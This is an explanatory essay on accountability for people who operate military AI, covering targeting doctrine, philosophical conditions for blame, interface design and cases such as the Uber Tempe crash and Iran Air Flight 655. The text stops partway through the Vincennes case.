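# Interfaces, training and the accountability of people who operate military AI

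## What operators and commanders do with military AI, and what accountability means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift more video and imagery than their analysts could watch, to suggest what to strike and with which weapon, and, in some air-defence systems, to fire. Commanders usually add that a person remains in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. His next sentence said that AI tools can reduce hours of work, and sometimes days, to seconds. *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), opens with both sentences. They are in tension, because the faster the process runs, the less clear it is what the human's final decision consists of.

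An operator runs an AI system or acts on its output, so image analysts and people who review proposed targets are operators, as are the crew of a missile battery. A commander decides whether a unit uses the system, where, and within what limits.

### Two kinds of system

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends, while a person makes the decision. The best-known military example is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Defense One (2026) summarizes Maven's work as generating targets, matching munitions to them, and assessing damage after a strike.

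Public demonstrations give a fair idea of what the user sees, and *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, summarizes them. Computer-vision models search live drone or satellite video and mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and people review the labels. The user can then select a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks nearby aircraft or other weapons, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike from the same interface and watches the result. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also answer typed questions and suggest courses of action. According to CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

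Other systems can fire without a person ordering each shot. Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system, and Aegis, a similar system on warships, entered service in the 1980s. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that both can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators activate that mode. The crew's role is then what engineers call supervisory control. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* defines this in a way that fits a Patriot crew well, with the human setting the overall goals, monitoring whether things are proceeding normally, and stepping in when they are not.

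Military writers describe the difference with the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop", where the loop is the cycle of detecting, deciding and firing. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, the political scientist Ingvild Bode (2025) defines an operator in the loop as one who has to authorise the release of force. An operator on the loop watches a system that can detect and fire by itself, and may have only a time-limited veto. A simple test is whether force is used if the operator does nothing. Patriot in automatic mode launches the interceptor, while no strike takes place with Maven.

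Bode's third category, off the loop, covers systems that identify, track and attack without human involvement or oversight, and she uses the term "autonomous weapon system" only for those. A broader definition, also common, includes any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Under that definition, Patriot in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon system even when a crew is watching it. The broader definition is more useful for deciding what the crew can be held accountable for.

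None of these phrases specifies how much the person contributes. Bode warns that a human in the loop may be there to reassure and have little effect on the decision. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, cite the basic premise that pressing a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding, does not count as human control.

The border between the two kinds of system also moves. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports for the defence publisher Janes that parts of the platform behind Maven can run automatically to the point where a person approves a target and the system makes the whole connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. That soldier is in the loop by Bode's definition, but the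 soldier's role has shrunk to one act of approval. Loitering munitions, which circle an area until they have something to attack, are weapons that also fall near the border. Operators usually approve the attack, though Bode cites reports from Ukraine of munitions that use force without approval in the last stage of flight.

### One target, from sensor to strike

Suppose a drone is filming a road, and software draws a yellow box around a truck that may be carrying a rocket launcher. The US joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), sets out six steps for dealing with a target that turns up during operations: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists the same six steps and gives their colloquial name, the kill chain.

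At the find step, an image analyst sees the truck, the box and the label, and decides whether the detection deserves more attention. The detection can go forward as a potential target, pass to the slower process for planned strikes, or stay under observation. It can also be dropped, and in some cases added to the no-strike list, the register of things that forces may not attack. An analyst who rejects the label here stops the process before anyone has committed a weapon.

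To fix the truck, analysts turn more sensors on it and confirm what it is and exactly where it is. They are responsible for giving the next person a positive identification, which must be based on observed characteristics such as the truck's appearance or its electronic emissions. *JP 3-60* allows for technical recognition methods as well as human eyes, so a computer-vision label can presumably form part of the identification. A commander would want to decide in advance how large a part. If the evidence falls short, the analysts can withhold the identification, and the truck does not move to the next step.

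Meanwhile, sensor operators track the truck and update the estimate of how long it will stay exposed. They have the most current picture of anyone in the chain. They decide where to point the sensors, and they can halt the process by reporting that they have lost the truck. The team will then probably have to fix the truck's location again, and perhaps find the truck again.

Most decisions are made at the target step. Staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, which are the orders limiting when and how forces may fire. They estimate the harm to nearby civilians, choose a weapon and propose an option. A military lawyer advises, and the commander or an officer with delegated authority approves or refuses. Other people and, with Maven, software produce most of what that officer sees: an identification, a damage estimate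 and a ranked list of ways to strike.

The US Army's manual, *FM 3-60*, separates vetting a target from validating it. Vetting checks whether the intelligence is accurate, for example whether an object is a launcher and is where the report places it. Validation checks whether the target fits the commander's guidance and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The manual expressly excludes the legal question from vetting. A strike on a correctly identified launcher can therefore still be unlawful if the launcher stands beside a crowded clinic and the expected harm is excessive. A conscientious lawyer can also clear a strike on a farm truck if nobody challenged the wrong identification.

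The order to engage then goes to an aircrew or an artillery unit, who must receive and understand it. In Air Force doctrine, the weapon's operator normally has the authority to fire in strikes already planned in the daily tasking order. For a target that emerged later, the crew may need someone outside the aircraft to declare them "cleared to target", and for certain sensitive targets the authority can be held above the joint force commander. Identification continues up to and during the strike. If a bus pulls up next to the truck, the crew or the people controlling the engagement can still hold fire, provided one of them can see the bus.

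Afterwards analysts assess the damage and may recommend a second strike. They can prevent that one, but the first is past stopping.

In practice the steps overlap. An armed drone can find and fix a target almost at once and strike it after a much shorter approval process. The Air Force acknowledges in the same doctrine that compressing the decision raises the risk, because there is less time to coordinate. Software can also reduce the number of people involved between the first detection and the order to fire. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, matched the performance of the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That comparison shows efficiency but doesn't measure how many nominated targets were correct, so CSIS's further claim that Maven speeds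 up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour needs separate evidence.

When a Patriot system is in automatic mode, it carries out the steps from detection to launch while the crew watches the tracks and their classifications on a screen. Nobody approves individual shots. People decide beforehand whether to permit automatic mode and under what conditions, and the crew may then have a chance to break off an engagement.

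### The operator's decision and the commander's

The analyst looking at the truck has to decide whether this one object, in this light, is a launcher. That requires knowing what evidence lies behind the yellow box and what else could have produced it. The commander had to decide, probably weeks before, whether the unit should use this detector in a district full of farm trucks, and with what checks. That requires knowing how the detector performs across the conditions where it will be used and how much the people running it can handle. Neither kind of knowledge can replace the other. DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, names both commanders and operators as people who must be able to exercise judgment over the use of force.

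*FM 3-60* makes the commander the final authority on targeting and acceptable levels of risk, who can delegate or withhold approvals. In a chapter on moral responsibility for civilian harm, S. Kate Devitt of the University of Queensland adopts an argument that a responsible commander uses only weapons whose purpose, capabilities and limitations he or she understands, limits where and when they are used, and may have to add supervision where many civilians are present. All of this happens before a potential target appears.

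Whether a person is acting as a commander or an operator depends on the task, not on their rank. An officer who sets a system's limits in the morning and approves one of its nominations in the afternoon has acted first as commander and then as operator, and needs the knowledge that each role requires.

Commanders have always depended on staff to process information, as Madison and colleagues point out, and armies have routines for checking that this dependence is safe. In a back brief, for example, subordinates explain in detail how they intend to carry out a mission, and the commander corrects any misunderstandings. Commanders cannot get a back brief from a target detector, so they need equivalent information from test results, developers, and operators who have watched it work and fail.

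### More than the screen

Human-system integration (HSI) means designing, testing and maintaining a system so that the people who use it can do their tasks effectively and safely. Failures often come from parts of the system other than the screen. Madison and colleagues count people, networks, processes and command-post operations as components of an army's command system, and they treat training as part of what makes that system usable. Two of their historical cases show why these components matter. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, units relied on radio without face-to-face briefings, and in the confusion a US aircraft attacked US marines. A better display would not have supplied the missing briefings. At Kunduz in Afghanistan in 2015, US forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital and killed 42 people, after poor intelligence and communication and a failure to positively identify the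 target. A better display might have helped in that case.

Procedures and culture matter as much. Air Force doctrine warns that staff caught up in the daily rhythm can slide into "blind target servicing", working through targets without asking what the strikes are for. Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that institutional rules, procedures and training cause much of the civilian harm that militaries attribute to accidents or a few bad soldiers. Even with a well-designed "reject" button, an analyst may have strong reasons not to press it if the unit prizes throughput.

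Operators also help maintain military AI. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne's exercises noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and took the problem directly to the developers, who improved it. This depended on soldiers who could recognise the decline and an organisation that let them contact the developers.

Bode thinks military planners often take too simple a view of how people and machines divide work. US and British documents tend to assign each the tasks it does best. Engineering researchers have objected for decades that handing a task to a machine changes the job left for people. An analyst who once searched the video now watches for the software's mistakes, and people find it hard to stay vigilant for long periods.

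In this research, situational awareness means that an operator perceives what is happening, understands it and foresees what comes next. For example, the analyst spots the truck, realises that it is leaving a firing position, and expects it to reach a village within minutes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to research that Bode cites, pressure and stress, which are both present in combat, make this bias stronger.

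### Which responsibility "accountability" means

Suppose the truck was carrying irrigation pipe, and the strike killed its driver. The question "Who was responsible?" has several meanings, which Devitt sorts using a list of five from the 2023 Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI.

Causal responsibility is about what caused an outcome. The detector's error, the analyst's confirmation, the officer's approval and the release of the weapon were all causes of the driver's death. Moral responsibility is about who is answerable for the death, and legal responsibility is about who is liable for it. Role responsibility is about who had which duty. The analyst had a duty to check the label, the commander had a duty to set limits, and somebody else had a duty to train the analyst. Devitt's last type, virtue responsibility, is about how trustworthy a person or an organisation is.

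When armed forces promise that a human remains accountable, they chiefly mean that a human is morally responsible. That person must answer for the decision and can be blamed or sanctioned if it was faulty. The detector can be a cause of the death, but it cannot answer for it or bear a penalty, which is why the promise has to name a human.

Causing harm is not enough for accountability either. A pilot who released a bomb on an approved order, at coordinates he could not check, helped cause the driver's death but may owe no more than an honest account of what he did. Whether blame is fair also depends on what a person knew and could have changed. Role responsibility helps identify the right people to question, since people normally answer for what it was their duty to do. Legal liability overlaps with accountability but has its own tests. Devitt, again following Crawford, observes that international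 criminal law sets a very high bar of proof because it concentrates on individuals and their intentions. A commander who set careless limits might deserve to lose the command without having committed any crime.

The Declaration treats responsibility as a relationship, so it matters whom a person answers to as well as what they answer for. An operator answers to a commander, and a commander answers to superiors and, less directly, to the public. The organisation also has duties to its operators. Devitt goes further and treats military organisations themselves as morally responsible, but acknowledges that some philosophers reject this because an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. The disagreement matters in practice in a case like the truck's, where the analyst, the lawyer, the approving officer and the pilot may each have acted defensibly on what the previous person gave them.

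## When it is fair to hold an operator accountable

An inquiry into the strike on the farm truck would probably start with the analyst, because everyone after her relied on her identification. Whether she deserves blame turns on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they knew enough about the situation, could have acted differently and were free to decide.
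2. For people who work with an AI system, the interface, the pace of the work and the training largely determine whether they meet those conditions.
3. So an operator whose organisation failed to provide a usable interface, enough time or proper training deserves less blame, and sometimes none.

Devitt sets out conditions for blame that are meant for military use. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she calls people blameworthy when their faulty action caused a harm or contributed significantly to it. They must also have had situational awareness, the ability to intervene, and autonomy over the decision, which coercion takes away. She excuses people who had wrong or incomplete information, unless their own actions kept them from learning what they needed to know.

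If accountability required complete information, almost nobody in a war could be held accountable. Missing information can excuse an operator only if it bears on the decision. Not knowing the driver's name does not excuse the analyst. But her ignorance matters a great deal if she did not know that the detector mistakes racks of pipe for launch tubes, and would have looked again had she known.

### What the analyst had to know

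Philosophers call the requirement of knowledge the epistemic condition and treat it separately from the requirement of control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates it with John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. We would normally blame John only if he knew what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might follow, and that he could have done something else. If he mistook the button for a light switch, he knew he was pressing a button but not that he was starting a treadmill.

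The analyst was in a similar position. She knew she was confirming a label, but not that she was identifying a farm truck as a weapon. A log of her clicks would show only that she confirmed the label, so a complete record of human approvals is weak evidence that anyone understood what they approved.

Philosophers disagree about how much of the outcome an operator must have foreseen to be held accountable. Some require a belief that exactly this kind of event could result, while others require only a general belief that someone might get hurt. The general version is too easy to satisfy here, because every operator knows that software makes mistakes. The specific version would excuse too much if the operator had to have imagined the exact event that occurred. A sensible standard lies somewhere between the two. The operator should have known the conditions in which errors become likely, because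 she needs that knowledge to judge when to look twice.

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that people can deserve blame for going ahead when they are unsure whether an act is permissible. An analyst who seriously doubts an AI system's label cannot confirm it and later use ignorance as an excuse.

The premise about knowledge is otherwise well supported. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, find little disagreement that blameless ignorance of the facts is an excuse. The disputes are about whether ignorance of right and wrong is also an excuse, and about what makes ignorance blameless.

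Operators need time as well as information to have control and act freely. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, quotes Peter Asaro's requirements for a legitimate decision to kill: the person who verifies the target must have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable. An armed force that only holds this person accountable has met the easiest requirement and left the others unmet.

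### Ignorance that operators bring on themselves

John might have thrown away the instruction booklet unread, or walked past a sign saying that the button starts the treadmill. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", meaning something a person does, or fails to do, that leaves them ignorant later. Most philosophers think such ignorance is not a full excuse. A military operator does the equivalent by skipping the training module on a detector's weaknesses or closing a warning unread.

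It is harder to say when the benighting act itself deserves blame. Suppose an analyst skipped the module because he assumed that it repeated last year's. Volitionists such as the philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen would ask whether he knew that skipping it was wrong. If he did not, they would ask whether he was to blame for that ignorance, and would keep tracing back until they found a moment when he knowingly did wrong. If there was no such moment, they would excuse him. Since people seldom knowingly do wrong, this argument would excuse most wrongdoing that involves ignorance, and most philosophers conclude from this that the argument is flawed.

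William FitzPatrick offers a more usable test. He holds that ignorance is culpable when people could reasonably have been expected to inform themselves but failed to because of faults such as laziness, overconfidence or incuriosity. Neil Levy objects that an arrogant person who doesn't recognise his arrogance has no reason, from his own point of view, to change. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes another rival to volitionism, on which ignorance is culpable whenever it stems from a lack of moral concern. An analyst who skipped the module because he did not care whom the detector mistook for an enemy would be culpable on that view too.

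FitzPatrick's test suits a disciplinary system best, because it depends on the opportunities a person had. An analyst whose unit put him on shift during the course did not cause his own ignorance. A unit can also make the philosophical dispute matter less in practice by telling every analyst that the module is compulsory and why, and having them sign to confirm they were told. Anyone who then skips it does so knowingly, so even a volitionist could blame him.

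Judging how an operator responded to a warning requires similar care. An operator who closes a rare warning unread clearly commits a benighting act, meaning one that keeps them from learning what they should know. This is much less clear if the warning is the three-hundredth identical one that day and all the others proved false. In that case, the person who designed the warnings should have to explain why so many were false.

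### Intent, recklessness and negligence

Actions can be faulty in different ways, each of which requires different knowledge of the system.

An operator who intends to cause wrongful harm can fairly be held accountable even if she understands very little about the system. Suppose a detector labels a truck carrying pipe as a launcher, and an analyst who can see the pipe confirms the label because she wants the driver dead. She needs to know only that her confirmation can lead to a strike. The detector's mistake may help her hide her intent, but it doesn't excuse her.

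Devitt defines recklessness as being able to foresee a harm and doing nothing to prevent it. Officers lawfully approve some strikes in which they expect civilian harm, so for targeting the definition must also require that the person had no good reason to take the risk. For example, an analyst is reckless if she knows that the detector is unreliable at dusk, sees that it is dusk, and has time for a second look but doesn't take one. To show recklessness, an inquiry needs evidence that she knew of the weakness, such as a training record or a fault report she wrote.

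Negligence means failing to consider probable harmful consequences. The negligent analyst never asked herself whether dusk made a difference. She can be negligent without having known about the flaw, but only if she had a duty to think of it and a fair chance to do so. Poor preparation therefore matters most in cases of negligence, because what we can expect of a reasonable analyst depends on what she learned in training and what she could see on her screen.

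Negligence is also the fault for which philosophers find blame hardest to justify. Volitionists would excuse the negligent analyst unless her inattention resulted from something she knew was wrong. Their opponents, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls capacitarians, blame people who should have known better and could have. The capacitarian view is closer to ordinary practice, but an inquiry that adopts it has to examine whether the analyst really could have known better.

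### One flaw, three analysts

Suppose testers find that a detector labels trucks carrying pipe as rocket launchers when the sun is low. Months later, it mislabels a truck carrying pipe at dusk, and the strike that follows kills the driver.

In one version of the story, nobody told the analyst about the testers' report, and she confirmed the label because it looked right to her. Like John with his light switch, she deserves no blame for the mistake, though the people who failed to pass on the report may well deserve some. Her excuse would be weaker if the pipe was plainly visible in the video, because she could then have recognized it without the report.

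In another version, the analyst heard about the flaw at a briefing and forgot it. Philosophers discuss forgetting through George Sher's story of Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school, gets drawn into a dispute that lasts for hours, and returns to find the dog unconscious. She meant no harm and could not have predicted the delay, yet many people would blame her. Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that the bad outcome misleads people into thinking she did not care. An experimental study by Samuel Murray and colleagues suggests instead that ordinary people mainly ask whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember.

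That test suits the analyst's case. She deserves some blame if she was briefed that morning and was rested, but very little if the flaw was one line among two hundred slides shown four months earlier and she was in the eleventh hour of a shift. In that case, more of the blame should go to whoever relied on her memory when a note on the screen would have been enough.

In the last version, the analyst remembers the flaw but has no time to use what she knows. The software forwards every detection that nobody rejects within five seconds, and nine arrive at once. She cannot check them all, so she lacks control despite her knowledge. If the software instead forwarded only the detections she confirmed, she would lose most of her excuse, because withholding a confirmation takes no time. She would regain some of it if her superiors punished analysts for being slow, because she would be less free to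 withhold.

An inquiry should also look at the days before the strike. If the analyst had known all week that the pace made checking impossible and kept quiet, she passed up a chance to act. If she reported it and was ordered to carry on, the main fault lies with whoever gave the order. To tell which happened, the inquiry needs evidence of what she knew at the time, and gathering it is one purpose of the interview questions Devitt proposes for operators.

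### The moral crumple zone

After a real accident, people often assign blame before anyone has drawn such distinctions. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that they tend to blame the nearest human. The title refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a person with only limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

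One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

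Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and a pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. At the most extreme angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover. But two of the three had mainly flown highly automated aircraft, and she cites research showing that manual skills fade when automation does the flying.

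Both accidents support the premise that interfaces and training shape what operators can know and do. They do not establish how much blame the operators deserved, and Elish does not try to. Her paper covers public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that no dose had been delivered. By the time the public heard about it, investigators had spent months studying the causes and had found the manufacturer at fault. She concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident.

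The term means more than "scapegoat", because the rules themselves can shift blame toward the operator. Elish writes that under US certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only component that can officially have failed.

### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

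The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and ignored her earlier positions after each switch, so it could not predict her path. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then wait one second before braking, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take control. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during autonomous driving. In Volvo's later simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

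Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked down again about six seconds before the car hit Herzberg, looked up about one second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Records showed that a television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip.

On these facts, the operator meets the conditions for blame. She had trained for at least three weeks, including on the system's limitations and on jaywalking pedestrians, and had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The company had forbidden phone use, and nobody forced her to look away. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

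It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency as contributing causes. The company had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier, while other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber knew that operators used their phones, because it had caught 18 of them in the preceding year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings.

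Devitt thinks that the job's demands were unrealistic, since decades of research show that attention drifts when people monitor a machine that rarely fails. That is a good excuse for losing focus, but a weaker one for putting on a television programme. Vasquez's lawyers, however, said that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on her work phone while the show played on the passenger seat, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports. If they were right, her employer's software helped distract her, and she deserves less blame.

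Devitt also writes, incorrectly, that a judge found the operator "solely liable" and entirely blameworthy. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment under a plea agreement. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Devitt's source for the outcome dates from 2019, before Vasquez was charged.

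Vasquez was therefore only partly a moral crumple zone. She had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, and some blame was fair. Elish's idea better fits how Uber was treated. The local police chief suggested within days that the company was probably not at fault, and prosecutors later declined to charge it. But Vasquez's guilt does not reduce Uber's, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. A missile crew watching an automatic system through an uneventful night has much the same job as she had, so an armed force that assigns it should expect attention to drift and plan for it.

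### Does responsibility come with the job?

One objection is that soldiers accept responsibility when they accept their role, regardless of what they knew at the time. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine that lists responsibility, authority and accountability as things a commander has. US aviation rules similarly make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft.

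An analyst's role obliges her to learn her system, give an honest account of what she did, and tell someone if she is not ready. These duties do not mean that she deserves punishment whenever the system fails. The doctrine rightly lists authority alongside accountability, and an analyst who cannot reject a label or slow the queue has very little authority. The case for holding commanders accountable is stronger, because they can refuse to use a system and have their own duties under the law of command responsibility.

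### Discipline, redress and degrees of blame

Excusing ignorance might also weaken discipline, because it gives operators a reason to stay ignorant and to tell every inquiry that their training was poor. The rule on culpable ignorance removes most of the incentive to stay ignorant, because an operator who avoids learning loses the excuse. Punishing operators who never had a chance to learn gives the people who failed to train them no reason to do better. After the crash in Tempe, Uber put a second operator back in the car, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away, and kept the Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Vasquez, the operator in the crash, could not have made any of these changes. A commander can also retrain an operator or take her off a system without blaming her.

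Excuses come in degrees, which makes the worry about discipline less serious. Gunnar Björnsson, whose view appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, argues that people deserve less blame when their circumstances made it harder to show proper moral concern. He compares an ancient slaveholder with a modern one. The same reasoning plausibly extends to attention and knowledge. A half-trained analyst with ten seconds to decide deserves less blame for a mistake than a fully trained one with two minutes, and military sanctions can reflect this because they range from a reprimand to a court martial. The danger is that an inquiry divides responsibility among so many people that nobody faces a meaningful sanction.

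A state can compensate the driver's family for what its forces did, even if the analyst is not found guilty. Schraagen's collection *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024) has separate chapters on the liability of states and of programmers. Money may not satisfy a family that wants somebody to answer for the death, and excusing the analyst does take something from them if nobody else comes forward. But punishing her for a flaw that others concealed would give the family a false answer about who was responsible.

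### The responsibility gap

The hardest objection is that there will be some deaths for which nobody meets the conditions for blame, however good the training. An AI system might do something that its developers, commander and operator could not have foreseen or stopped, and the system itself cannot be held responsible either. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt argues that a person may be unable to oversee military AI properly when there are too many systems to watch, when a system acts faster than anyone can follow, or when it is so slow and uneventful that nobody can keep paying attention. She proposes making the decision earlier, modelled on the documents in which patients specify their medical care in case they later cannot decide. Commanders would study a system in simulation, with fast actions slowed down and slow ones speeded up, and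 then authorise in advance what it may do. They would be responsible for that authorisation. The proposal works only as far as the simulation resembles the operation, and Devitt leaves open whether such systems can be predictable enough.

The size of the gap also depends on how much a person must foresee to be responsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists whether responsibility for consequences requires foreseeing them as one of the two main debates in the field. If general foresight is enough, few errors fall into the gap, because anyone who fields a detector knows that it will sometimes be wrong. That standard was too loose for the analyst, who had to judge a single truck. It is more reasonable for the commander, who decided to use the detector on thousands of trucks and so accepted some rate of error. The commander can therefore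 bear serious responsibility for a death even when the analyst is blameless.

There will probably still be some deaths for which nobody deserves blame. Crawford thinks that armed forces call too many deaths accidents, but accepts that some really are accidents. Before anyone declares a responsibility gap, an inquiry should establish whether an ordinary test would have found the fault and, if so, who decided not to run it.

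## What the operator must understand about the interface

Whether the analyst could have known better depends first on what the interface showed her. An interface is the hardware and software through which a person follows what a machine is doing and gives it commands. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that when people run a system from a distance, an interface stands between their senses and the machine. The analyst saw the truck only on video, with a yellow box and the word "launcher".

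### What the screen has to show

The camera recorded a long vehicle with tubes on its back, and the software inferred the label from that image, though the label looks like a report of something seen. The analyst's job is to compare the inference with what the camera recorded, so she needs the raw picture, at full resolution, next to the label.

The operator also needs to see how certain the system is. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a display that shows a green light when a value is above 50% and a red one otherwise. A tiny change near 50% flips the light, while 51% and 99% look identical. Engineers can steady a display by making it slower to switch, but this hides useful hints that the evidence is weak, such as a label flickering between "launcher" and "truck".

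Items on the same screen can differ greatly in age, so each needs its own date. The video may be live while the outline of a nearby clinic comes from a database that nobody has checked for years. The software may also hide detections that score below a set cut-off, so a road with no marked vehicles may still have several that scored just below it. An analyst who doesn't know about the cut-off will assume the road is empty.

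A Patriot crew should be able to see at all times, without opening a menu, whether the system is in automatic mode. They also need to know whether the machine or a person took each action. Similarly, an analyst who mistakes a label typed by a colleague for the software's output may count the colleague's opinion twice.

### A classifier with no "I don't know"

Operators use a mental model, their working idea of how a system behaves, to predict what it will do and to fill in what the screen doesn't show. This model can be wrong. In an example from a US Defense Department guide, a user believes that a classifier can answer "I don't know", when in fact it always returns its best guess.

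Suppose engineers trained the detector on launchers, buses and tanks. For each image it computes a raw score *z* for every class, and a common formula turns the scores into shares:

*p*(class) = e^*z*(class) ÷ the sum of e^*z* over all classes

The shares always add up to 1, and the class with the largest share becomes the label. A farm truck belongs to none of the three classes, but its shares might still come out as 0.62 for launcher, 0.25 for bus and 0.13 for tank. The 0.62 only compares a launcher with a bus and a tank, so it does not mean there is a 62% chance that the truck is a launcher.

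From there, a wrong strike needs no further malfunction:

1. The screen shows "launcher", with no score and no runner-up.
2. The analyst assumes that the software would have shown "unknown" if the image had been doubtful. She concludes that it found good grounds for the label.
3. She looks at the blurred tubes, which fit a launcher well enough, and confirms.
4. Her confirmation goes forward as a positive identification. The lawyer and the approving officer believe that a machine and a person reached it separately, although she leaned on the machine.
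5. They check everything else on the premise that the truck is a launcher, and the officer approves the strike.

The analyst reasoned sensibly from a false belief, and telling her to be more careful would not correct it. She may have brought it from an older system that did have an "unknown" label.

A designer can make the software show "unidentified" whenever the largest share is below 0.7. This truck would then get no label, but neither would some real launchers. The fix is also partial, because a classifier can still give one label a share of 0.95 when the object is unfamiliar. Larwood and colleagues suggest a warning when a system nears the limits of the conditions it was designed for, but concede that these limits can be hard to detect.

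So the analyst needs the right mental model even after the fix, though it does not have to include the formula. A reasonable test is to ask her what the screen would show if the camera pointed at a kind of object the software was not trained on. If she answers that it would probably show one of the usual labels, perhaps with a high score, her model is good enough for this purpose. Her answer can go out of date because, as Puscas notes, some systems continue to learn over time, and their operators then need further training.

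### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing 290 people. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared what the crew remembered with the data tapes from the ship's Aegis system.

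The captain, Will Rogers, and his senior officers faced four large screens, which showed each aircraft as a symbol with its course and speed. Live altitude appeared only on a small readout at each console, for the aircraft selected there. Rogers had selected the gunboats, and in any case he usually left the readout to operators who were better trained to read it.

The airliner's transponder sent a civilian code throughout the flight, and Aegis never recorded a military code for that aircraft. But the device that displayed transponder codes covered only one patch of sky, which the operator had to move by hand to follow an aircraft. The identification supervisor left it near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. There it picked up a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, possibly from an aircraft on the ground. He reported a possible F-14, and another operator tagged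 the airliner "F-14" on the large screen.

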